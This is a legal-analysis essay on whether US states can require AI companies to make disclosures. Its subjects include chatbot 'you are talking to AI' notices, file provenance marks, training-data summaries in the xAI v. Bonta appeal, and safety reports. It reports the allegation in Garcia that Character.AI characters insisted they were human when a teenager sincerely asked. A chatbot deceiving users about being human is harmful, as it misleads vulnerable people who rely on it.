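A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a notice law compels speech by the company that offers it. The company can argue that the state is interrupting a conversation that is the company's own expression. It can also defend its users' right to receive that conversation. Both arguments assume that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot writes.

The best-known ruling on that question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. He had grown attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

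In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared the chatbot to video game characters and social media posts without explaining why the similarity mattered. She also relied on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots.

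Conway did not decide that chatbot output is unprotected, although people often describe the ruling that way. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such an early ruling immediately. The case later settled, so it did not resolve whether chatbot output is protected.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), published by the technology policy group TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output for two reasons. The first is the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American reader, not the Chinese publisher. Barthold reasons that readers have the same right to receive words produced by a program.

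Barthold also argues that AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data, set objectives and decide what their systems should refuse to write. When Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures in 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they had let in many groups without editing their messages. On this view, a company can have a protected interest in its system's output as a whole without choosing each sentence.

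Garcia's lawyers see the chatbot as a product. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they say the central question is whether the language model is defective and harms young people in foreseeable ways. Conway partly agreed, allowing product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

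Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls that division illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. This criticism is too broad when the defect is a missing age check, which a court can describe without quoting any conversations. It is much stronger for human mannerisms, which in a text chatbot consist entirely of words. Barthold adds that books and films are products too.

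Goldman also argues that words are plainly speech and that the harder question is who is speaking. That seems right. A company has less control over any one reply than a newspaper editor has over an article, which may affect who is liable for the reply. But a state that ordered chatbots never to criticize the governor would be suppressing speech, and the lack of a human author would not make that acceptable. Higher courts will probably protect most chatbot output for that reason, even if they let some legal claims about chatbot design proceed.

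### Why the notice faces review either way

Courts can review a notice law under the First Amendment even if chatbot output has no protection. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the government's meat labels as compelled speech because the companies had to make a statement, even though meat itself isn't speech. A company that must tell customers "this is AI" is also being made to speak.

Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech matters more for deciding which test applies. If they are only the behavior of a product, the notice is an ordinary product label, and a state can ask for lenient *Zauderer* review. If they are fully protected speech, challengers can compare the notice to the disclosure that North Carolina required fundraisers to make in *Riley*. Barthold wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to chatbot notices, and points out that charging a subscription doesn't turn a conversation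 into commercial speech.

The state's best answer is that the notice describes the service, not the subject of the conversation. A newspaper's articles have full protection, but a state can still require the publisher to say clearly that a subscription renews automatically. A chatbot notice on a sign-up page is similar. A notice inside the conversation is less so, especially if it interrupts a story or a political discussion, but users are most likely to need the notice during the conversation.

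States can also cite the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling in *Sanchez*, because "our chatbot is software" is a much simpler statement about a company's own operations than an emissions report. Judges will probably treat a short notice as commercial speech, but the question is open.

Listeners' rights are a weaker argument against notices than against bans. A notice takes no information away from the user, and commercial speech doctrine values disclosure partly because it informs listeners. The argument is stronger if a law makes users do something before they can continue, as the postcard rule did in *Lamont*. New York's newest law comes closer to that because it requires providers to check users' ages by several methods (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

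### One notice: "you are talking to AI"

Even Barthold accepts that "I am not a human" is factual and uncontroversial in this setting. A company knows whether software writes its replies, and nobody disputes it. A law requiring the statement "this program cannot feel anything" would be harder to defend, because philosophers and some AI researchers dispute whether that is true of every system. None of the laws in the table requires such a statement.

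A single notice is also a light burden, because it can be one line and most of the laws let the company choose the wording. Any real dispute would be about whether the notice prevents deception. Barthold doubts that children believe chatbots are human and calls a required notice "infantilizing overkill". But Garcia alleged that Character.AI's characters often insisted they were real people when users asked, and that her son believed them. A user can also know that an app uses AI and still wonder, after weeks of intimate messages, whether a person has taken over.

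California, Oregon and Maine require their general notices only where people might mistake a chatbot for a human. This limit fits even the narrowest reading of *Zauderer*, under which a disclosure must prevent deception. It also means that a service may need no further notice if its name and screen make clear that it is not human. But operators can't be sure when they must give the notice. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that SB 243 doesn't explain how to apply its reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. The uncertainty is probably not enough for a vagueness claim, because a company can remove it by truthfully stating, in one sentence, that its chatbot is not human.

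New York and Washington avoid the uncertainty by requiring a notice in every companion interaction, so their laws also cover adults who deliberately downloaded an AI companion and know what it is. FIRE objects that blanket notices cover many ordinary, low-risk conversations. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but *Zauderer* does not require a perfect fit, and one unnecessary line does little harm. A single notice would probably survive even the *Central Hudson* test.

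Utah's mental health chatbot law, HB 452, has a different weakness because it requires a notice when a conversation resembles what someone would tell a therapist in confidence. Barthold asks where therapy ends and life advice begins, and whether special rules should start when a user mentions being unhappy. A rule that depends on the topic of a conversation is easier to attack as content-based than one that covers every conversation on a service. An operator can avoid much of the practical difficulty by giving the notice before a conversation starts.

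### A reminder every three hours

A true statement is still factual when repeated, but the state has to explain why users need to see it again. During a five-and-a-half-hour conversation with a companion chatbot, Washington requires two notices for an adult, one at the start and one after three hours, and six for a minor, because a minor's reminders come every hour. The state could argue that a long, emotional conversation makes people lose sight of what they knew at the beginning. If a court applied the *Central Hudson* test, the state would need evidence that the reminders help.

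Barthold suggests that one notice a week might be acceptable, and compares hourly reminders to the cookie pop-ups that European privacy rules spread across the internet. The comparison is fair, since users quickly learn to dismiss such messages unread. It is less persuasive for a line of text every three hours, because few conversations would last long enough to trigger one. *American Beverage*, the case about warnings on soda advertisements, suggests that Washington would struggle to justify six reminders a day if a company challenging the law could show that one works as well.

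The word "continuing" is somewhat uncertain because, as Gluck points out, SB 243 doesn't specify how long a pause must be before the three-hour clock restarts. Someone who sends a message every 40 minutes throughout a school day might be having one conversation or several. A cautious operator can count from the day's first message and ignore the pauses, so this is more an inconvenience than a constitutional defect.

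California and Oregon also require the reminder to tell minors to take a break. This part is much more vulnerable than the rest because it is advice. As Barthold argues, it conveys the government's opinion about how long young people should spend with a chatbot. *Zauderer* covers only facts, so California would have to defend the advice under a stricter test, even though the opinion is sensible and most parents probably share it. If the state lost, a judge could remove the advice and keep the reminder that the chatbot is not human, because SB 243's valid provisions survive if others fall.

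Requiring reminders for minors also raises the problem of identifying them. Barthold argues that special rules for children push services to check everyone's age, which burdens adults who want to read or talk anonymously. SB 243 largely avoids this by covering only users whom the operator actually knows to be minors. Oregon's law also applies when an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia limits this duty based on the risk of sexual content. A challenge in those two states could focus on the age check rather than the reminder.

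### A warning that chatbots may not suit some minors

SB 243 requires every operator to disclose to all users, including adults, that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The burden is small because the law sets no size or schedule for the warning and lets the operator put it in the app or browser.

It is much less clear whether the warning is factual. California can argue that the words "may" and "some" make the warning almost impossible to dispute. At least a few children will have a bad experience with nearly any product, and the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide involve much worse. But "suitable" is a judgment that depends on what a family values and what the chatbot does, and the law requires the same warning for a gentle storytelling companion and for one that produces sexual content.

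The Ninth Circuit's glyphosate decision is a serious obstacle for California because the court judged the glyphosate warning by the message readers would take from it. Parents may read "may not be suitable for some minors" as an official finding that the chatbot harms children. The operator would then have to criticize its own service in the state's words, although much more mildly than under the social media warnings that Bilyk describes.

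The ruling against Colorado's social media warning, *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), could also affect California's chatbot warning. NetChoice (2026) cites the ruling in a complaint against a similar Minnesota law and notes that Colorado's appeal is before the Tenth Circuit. California could argue that its warning is different because it is shorter and makes no claim about medical research, but the appeal may still show how skeptical judges are of warnings about young people's use of technology.

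This warning is therefore the weakest of the three duties, and it would probably fail if a court applied the glyphosate decision literally. California could replace it with statements that a company can verify and that would give parents more information, such as "this service can produce sexual content" or "we do not check users' ages".

A warning for a person in immediate danger is easier to justify. All twelve companion laws require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Barthold, who opposes most of these laws, thinks a referral requirement could survive even strict scrutiny, because preventing suicide is a compelling interest and the message goes only to someone who may need it. He objects instead to the private lawsuits that SB 243 allows, because he expects companies to send referrals at odd moments to avoid liability.

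### When the character claims to be human

In role-play, the user often wants the chatbot to claim that it is human. A user talking to a fictional ship's captain would be annoyed if the captain kept mentioning software. A notice law doesn't have to spoil the story, because the company can put the notice in a banner above the conversation. Voice services can't show a banner, so they would have to interrupt the captain or give the notice before the story begins.

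Washington's law causes more difficulty because it also restricts what the chatbot may write. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing any output that conflicts with the notice. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that mentions being born in Bristol while playing a fictional captain. Tobey and colleagues say that Washington's rule protects every user, while similar rules in several other states protect only minors.

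If chatbot output is protected, a ban on chatbot characters claiming to be human restricts the content of fiction and is much harder to defend than a required notice. Goldman treats a character's insistence that it is real as editorial content, not a marketing claim. That reasoning works when the user has set up the story and understands it, but not when a lonely user steps out of the story and sincerely asks whether anyone is there. Conway allowed Garcia's deceptive practices claim to continue partly because of chatbots' denials that they were AI, and Barthold concedes that a legislature could conceivably ban chatbots from actively deceiving people about being human.

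Washington's courts could protect fiction by interpreting "reasonable measures" to require an honest answer only when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human. Utah's law already comes close to that rule because it requires a clear and unambiguous request. Software will sometimes misclassify questions, but a company can program it to step out of character briefly when it is unclear whether a question is part of the story.

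New York's law of October 28, 2026 raises the same problem for children. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), including pretending to be human, according to LaCasse. A court could shut down a chatbot that violates the law. If "pretending" includes openly playing a role, a 15-year-old couldn't rehearse a scene with a companion chatbot playing Juliet. A court would have good reason to apply the law only to real deception, particularly since the Supreme Court has held that video games with dialogue and characters have full First Amendment protection even when the players are children.

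### Anonymous people and mixed replies

Companion laws regulate operators, so they don't affect someone who uses software to post under a pen name, but a general bot law could. Suppose a city employee has an AI agent publish criticism of the mayor from an anonymous account. A rule requiring a bot label on the account wouldn't reveal the employee's name, so it would be milder than the law in *McIntyre*. But if officials doubted whether the account was a bot, they might demand to know who ran it. SB 1001 reduces that risk by requiring an intent to deceive, so the employee wouldn't have to disclose the bot when publishing honest criticism.

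SB 1001 also addresses accounts that mix human and automated posts. It defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person. An account probably falls outside the definition if an employee reads and approves each post, and probably falls within it if the employee gives the agent a general instruction and stops checking. An employee who skims the posts and occasionally changes a word is somewhere in between, and the law gives no way to measure that contribution.

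In customer service and crisis support, a person may take over from the software partway through a conversation, which can make a required notice false. New York's notice tells users that they are not communicating with a human. That stops being true if an employee takes over, and *Zauderer* review doesn't cover false statements. Oregon's notice has the same problem because it says the user is interacting with artificial output and not a natural person. Washington's notice describes the chatbot itself as artificial, so it remains true when a person joins. This wording suits Washington's law, which allows a human to step in and refer a user to crisis services.

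When a chat passes between a chatbot and a person, the company can usually keep its disclosure accurate by announcing the change. Accurate wording is harder to find when an employee edits half of an AI draft and sends it. The company could accurately say "AI helps write these replies", and if a state required inaccurate wording, the company could challenge the law as applied to it.

### Why no one appears to have sued

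As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against a chatbot notice law appears to have drawn public attention, though there could be a little-noticed one in a lower court. NetChoice, the most likely challenger, has instead been suing over social media warnings, including New York's. Foster describes New York's warnings as discouraging people from using the services.

Companies may have held back from challenging these laws partly because most of the companion chatbot laws have not taken effect. They may also have little reason to sue, because the notices cost little and many chatbots already identify themselves as AI. A company that would give the notice anyway has trouble showing that the law injures it. Companies being sued by grieving parents may also not want to argue in public for a right not to say whether a chatbot is human.

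A challenge to SB 243 also faces a procedural obstacle, because the law gives injured people the right to sue but does not assign enforcement to a state official. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that challengers to a Texas abortion law enforced by private lawsuits could not sue the state's attorney general or its judges in advance. A chatbot company might avoid that rule by showing that California's attorney general could enforce SB 243 through the state's unfair competition law. Otherwise, it may have to wait until a user sues and then raise the First Amendment as a defense. An early challenge is easier in Washington and New York, where the attorneys general can enforce the laws.

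Lawsuits by states may settle whether chatbot output is speech before any challenge to a notice does. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in 2026 over the human-like design of its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. The companies can raise the First Amendment in both cases, and an appeals court could then answer the question that *Garcia* left open.

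The first lawsuit against a chatbot law will probably challenge a requirement more demanding than a notice. California approved limits on chatbot sessions for children in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and New York's ban on unsafe features begins on January 1. Companies have more to gain from challenging these laws than from challenging a notice, because the laws restrict what chatbots do or how long children can use them. A plaintiff could add a claim against the notices to the same complaint at little extra cost.

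## What can a state require of the companies that build AI systems?

Separate California laws require large AI providers to mark the files their systems produce, developers to publish facts about their training data, and the largest developers to publish safety reports. No lawsuit against the marking law appears to have drawn public attention. The appeal in *xAI v. Bonta* concerns the training-data law and could decide how easily states can make AI companies disclose anything about how they work.

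### What California requires in a file

The AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires companies to mark AI-generated content. It was to take effect on January 1, 2026, but AB 853 delayed it to August 2, 2026, and added duties for other companies.

When someone uses a large provider's system to make a picture of a flooded street, the provider must put a latent disclosure in the file, and the user can't decline it. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or links to a permanent web page with this information. It must follow accepted industry standards and, as far as technology allows, be extraordinarily difficult to remove.

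The provider must also give users the option of including a manifest disclosure. Anyone who wants to pass the picture off as a photograph will omit it, so the act relies mainly on the hidden mark to expose deception.

People need software to read a hidden mark, so each provider must offer a free detection tool. Anyone can upload a file or paste a link to learn whether that provider's system created or altered the content. The tool only has to detect content from its own provider's system, so someone who doesn't know where a picture came from may have to try several tools.

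A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. The attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation from a provider, and each day counts as a separate violation.

| Start date | Who | Duty |
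|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Providers with more than 1,000,000 monthly users | Latent disclosure, optional manifest disclosure, free detection tool, license terms |
| January 1, 2027 | Online platforms with more than 2,000,000 monthly users | Look for provenance data in files, tell users about it, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it out |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures |
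| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | In new devices, offer a latent disclosure and turn it on by default |

### Is a hidden mark speech, and whose?

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) gives California some support for comparing a latent disclosure to an engine's serial number. The Second Circuit held that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did.

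A court would probably call a metadata mark speech because it does nothing except inform people, whereas the DVD program worked whether or not anyone read it.

The provider is most plausibly the speaker in a latent disclosure, since the disclosure describes the provider's own system. Users may still feel that the state has attached a message to their work. George Maynard had a similar complaint about the motto on his New Hampshire license plate. But he didn't object to the plate's number, and few people would argue that a state needs a compelling reason to require one. A latent disclosure is more like the number, since it identifies a source and expresses no opinion. The act also doesn't penalize users who remove the disclosure from their own files.

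If the mark is the provider's speech, California would want a court to treat it as commercial speech, but that is harder to justify than it looks. Courts have treated product disclosures as commercial because they inform people who are deciding whether to buy or use something. The person who generated the flooded street already knows where the picture came from, so the mark informs strangers who see it online, few of whom are deciding whether to use an image generator. The mark is still a brief, true statement about the company's own product, which should help California considerably, but the state would be safer defending the requirement as a technical standard.

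A platform has a different objection, because the state is making it display someone else's record on posts it didn't write. Under *Moody*, a court would ask whether that unduly burdens the platform's own expression, and a small link to a file's history probably doesn't. Platforms could also argue that Section 230 bars the requirement, as it did when California tried to make them label election deepfakes.

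The rule for download sites is the most vulnerable of the four because it is a prohibition. Researchers and companies often publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the rule bars sites that host them from knowingly offering a system that lacks the marks. A challenger could call this a ban on publishing software. California would answer, citing *Corley*, that it is regulating what the software does. The rule may achieve little, since people who download a system can often delete the part that adds the marks.

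### What the mark does to anonymity

*McIntyre* protects people who publish anonymously, and a mark that is hard to remove could threaten that protection. California's latent disclosure doesn't include the user's name, and the act bars the detection tool from showing data that someone could reasonably trace to a particular user. The tool can show data about the AI system, so a mayor's aide who uploads an anonymous cartoon will learn which company's system made it and when.

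The unique identifier is a greater risk. If the provider records which account produced each file, the identifier can be used to trace a cartoon to a customer. The aide won't get a name from the detection tool, but might get one by subpoenaing the provider. Courts often require people who want to unmask an anonymous critic to show first that they have a real legal claim. The act doesn't appear to require the provider to keep such records, so the provider could protect the cartoonist better by not keeping them.

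Cameras raise the same problem, but less seriously. A phone that first goes on sale in 2028 will by default record its maker, its model and the time in each picture. Phones already store most of this, often with a location, and the California law lets the owner turn the new disclosure off. Someone who photographs the police at a protest might want to turn it off, but many people never look at the setting.

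### Twelve facts about training data

AB 2013 requires a statement on the developer's website instead of a mark in each file. The "high-level summary" must cover these topics, among others:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which may be a range or an estimate
4. what types of data points they contain
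5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
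12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a program generated

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that California's training data disclosure law covers systems released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small developers. It does exempt systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. The law sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

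The summaries companies have posted are quite general. OpenAI groups its sources into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator checking whether a company trained on a particular drawing may find a source and a date range to investigate, but no searchable list of works.

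### Why xAI lost the first round

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that consumers care how a model performs, not how a company trained it, and that only competitors would study the details. They asked for strict scrutiny but maintained that the law was too poorly designed to pass any test.

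Judge Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he understood Ninth Circuit precedent to require starting with strict scrutiny for a public disclosure requirement unless the speech is commercial. The Ninth Circuit had already found some disclosures commercial, even though they weren't advertisements, because they gave information to people in "actual or potential" transactions. Bernal thought AB 2013's training-data summaries did the same for people choosing between AI models.

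He relied partly on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices to a state agency. The agency publishes the explanations unless they contain trade secrets. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

xAI argued that AB 2013 had a political purpose. It quoted a legislative document that described training data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and claimed that California wanted to influence what its models say. Bernal answered that the words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute mentions bias or regulates a model's output. In the excerpts that The Volokh Conspiracy published, he gives the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model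 on certain medical data before relying on its answers. Some customers may avoid a model because they suspect political bias in its data, but he thought they were entitled to.

LawAI, the institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, also finds xAI's discrimination argument weak. xAI pointed to the exemptions for security and defense systems, but those exemptions depend on what a system is for and don't obviously favor any opinion.

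Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. In *Milavetz*, the Court noted that it had once applied *Central Hudson* to advertisements that weren't inherently misleading, and AB 2013 doesn't concern advertisements.

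That choice is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, the phone radiation case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that don't prevent deception. Bernal was bound by that decision. He could point to *Stolfi*, which applied *Central Hudson* to a required report, but the reason he gave was the Supreme Court's practice, and in *CTIA* the Ninth Circuit had already considered how to read *Zauderer*.

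Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal found that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he thought evidence might later show that the summaries help little with important decisions, or that California had asked for more than it needed. He also noted that consumer curiosity is generally not a substantial interest. He therefore saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win.

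xAI can fairly complain about who bore the cost of the thin record. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that each side's burden of proof at the injunction stage is the same as at trial, and under *Central Hudson* it is the state that has to justify its law. If the evidence is too thin to tell whether a law is more extensive than necessary, that would ordinarily count against the state. California's answer is that common sense can supply some of the justification, as it did in *Milavetz*.

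xAI's other main claim was that California was taking its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had described its secrets too generally, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. For example, xAI had not alleged that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bernal also ruled against xAI on vagueness, for the reasons given earlier.

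### The appeal

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Its main argument is that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. A summary that the company would rather not write proposes nothing.

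xAI had already made this argument at length in *Stolfi*, where the drug companies were asking the Supreme Court to hear their case. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) compares the company's training data to a "secret sauce" and argues that silence can be as valuable to a business as speech. It warns that if every fact about a product is commercial speech, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. It quotes a 2014 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who feared there would be "no end" to what states could demand.

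But Kavanaugh wrote that in the meat label case, where he voted to uphold the labels. He was concerned about a state that offers no reason except that consumers want to know. *Central Hudson* addresses this by requiring a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. The Ninth Circuit's November ruling in *Sanchez*, which allowed some climate disclosures and blocked others, also shows that calling a report commercial doesn't make every demand lawful.

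xAI also objects that *Central Hudson* is a test for restrictions on commercial speech and has nothing to do with a company that isn't speaking. On that view a court has two choices. It can apply *Zauderer*, which xAI would confine to misleading advertisements and perhaps traditional health warnings, or it can apply strict scrutiny. The objection has some logic, since *Central Hudson* was about a ban on advertising. But it would mean that a state needs a stronger reason to make a company post a dataset's size than to stop the company from advertising it, and nothing about free speech seems to demand that.

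California replied in July that AB 2013 helps people choose between AI systems and that this is "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers add that the summaries can show where a system's limitations come from, and that xAI still hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources.

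Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit, wrote for itself and a coalition of 28 scholars and organizations. It compares the summary to an ingredient label. It also notes that the Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined as" speech that proposes a transaction, and that xAI's brief left out the word "usually". In response to xAI's point that it is unwilling to speak, LASST argues that drug makers don't want to list side effects either, and that a disclosure law would be pointless if it covered only what companies were happy to say.

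xAI compares AB 2013 to the social media law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp.* LASST responds that the social media law made companies reveal their views on subjects like hate speech, whereas AB 2013 asks for numbers and descriptions that the developer can put in its own words. This is right for most of the twelve topics. Two of them ask about purposes, namely how the datasets serve the system and why the developer cleaned them. Those leave more room for judgment, but "we removed duplicate pages" is hardly a political opinion.

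Comparing training data to ingredients has a drawback for California, because an ingredient list can be both ordinary commercial speech and valuable property. LASST points out that xAI's own lawyer made the comparison at the February hearing, but the lawyer was discussing trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit held that Massachusetts could not make cigarette companies hand over their ingredient lists for possible publication, because that would take their trade secrets. AB 2013 is less intrusive because it requires a summary, while Massachusetts demanded the ingredients of each brand by quantity.

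In a second brief, AI researchers and two organizations, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argue that training data can hide problems such as illegal material or questions from the tests used to evaluate a model. They say outsiders can't reliably detect these problems from a model's answers (quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). This responds to xAI's claim that only performance matters, because a model trained on the test questions will appear to perform better than it does. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* adds that removing dangerous material from training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological and other weapons. A developer's disclosure on the ninth topic, data cleaning, might show whether it has done this.

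The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports California. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute favors relaxed review for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products and finds no sign of an undue burden on xAI.

The vagueness of the posted summaries weakens both sides' arguments. If a page of broad categories is enough, the law poses little risk to xAI's secrets, but customers also learn little, which makes it harder for California to show that the law directly advances its interest. If the state can require details, the summaries become more useful but also more burdensome. At the oral argument on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state needs a good answer because the twelve topics are only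 a minimum.

As of November 28, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force. The trial court has paused its proceedings, so nobody is yet gathering the evidence that Bernal thought might change the result.

### What each possible ruling would mean

*Sanchez* came out nine days before the argument and makes xAI's main position harder to win. It treated emissions reports as commercial speech although they propose no transaction. xAI had argued that *Stolfi* was different because it involved reporting to the government rather than to the public, but the emissions reports in *Sanchez* are also public. Later Ninth Circuit panels must follow *Sanchez* unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court overturns it. xAI's best response is that some of the twelve topics resemble Scope 3 emissions because they require a company to find out about others. For example, a developer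 that has collected billions of web pages must find out about other people's copyrights to answer the fifth topic fully, though it would probably be enough to say that some of the data is copyrighted.

| If the Ninth Circuit holds that... | Training-data summaries | Labels and chatbot notices | Safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| the summaries are not commercial speech | Strict scrutiny; xAI probably gets its injunction | Labels in advertisements mostly safe; hidden marks and chatbot notices in doubt | Very hard to defend |
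| *Central Hudson* applies | In force for now; evidence decides the case later | States need evidence that labels help | Facts probably safe; forecasts and opinions in doubt |
| *Zauderer* applies | Probably safe | Short factual labels on commercial material probably safe | Facts safe; judgments about risk may not qualify |
| xAI wins or loses on trade secrets or vagueness alone | Depends on the ruling | Little effect | Little effect |

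Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including laws unrelated to AI. That is possible but somewhat overstated. xAI itself accepts disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, so a hotel would still have to label a generated picture of a pool it doesn't have. An injunction would also protect only xAI at first, although other developers in the circuit could then sue with a strong precedent. The article is more persuasive in arguing that even a win for California under *Central Hudson* would encourage lawsuits, because companies would have more grounds to argue that a state's evidence is too weak.

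Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure threaten safety-report laws most. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on new models when they release them. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Transformer also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws at risk. Some disclosures SB 53 requires are plainly factual, such as whether outside evaluators took part in testing. But a developer's view of how likely its model is to help someone make a weapon is a judgment on which developers disagree.

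The closest precedent is unfavorable to the states. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses "opine" on whether children might see harmful content. California can answer that preparing those reports pushed companies to decide which speech was harmful, and that reporting on biological weapons doesn't. That answer works less well against *Sanchez*, because the climate forecasts the court rejected there weren't about speech either.

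SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. If xAI is right that a report to the government differs from a statement to the public, such duties could survive even if a court struck down the requirement to publish frameworks. States would then have a partial alternative to public disclosure, but regulators would know more than customers, which is an odd result for a doctrine that values informing consumers.

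### Colorado: a wider law and a different federal objection

On April 9, 2026, xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205. The act covers AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Developers must disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it might pose. Companies that use such a system must tell people when it plays a part in a decision about them, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

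xAI's free speech claim goes beyond disclosure. The complaint calls developing an AI model an "expressive act" and argues that Colorado would force the company to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. This is a claim about what the model says, so a court could reject it and still strike down a disclosure, or accept it and leave the disclosures alone.

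The three disclosures deserve different treatment. How a developer trained its system is the kind of fact that AB 2013 already requires developers to disclose. A prediction of the discrimination a system might cause is much closer to the climate forecasts in *Sanchez*, and the subject is at least as contentious. The notice to an applicant is the easiest to defend because the company knows whether it used the system and is dealing with the applicant.

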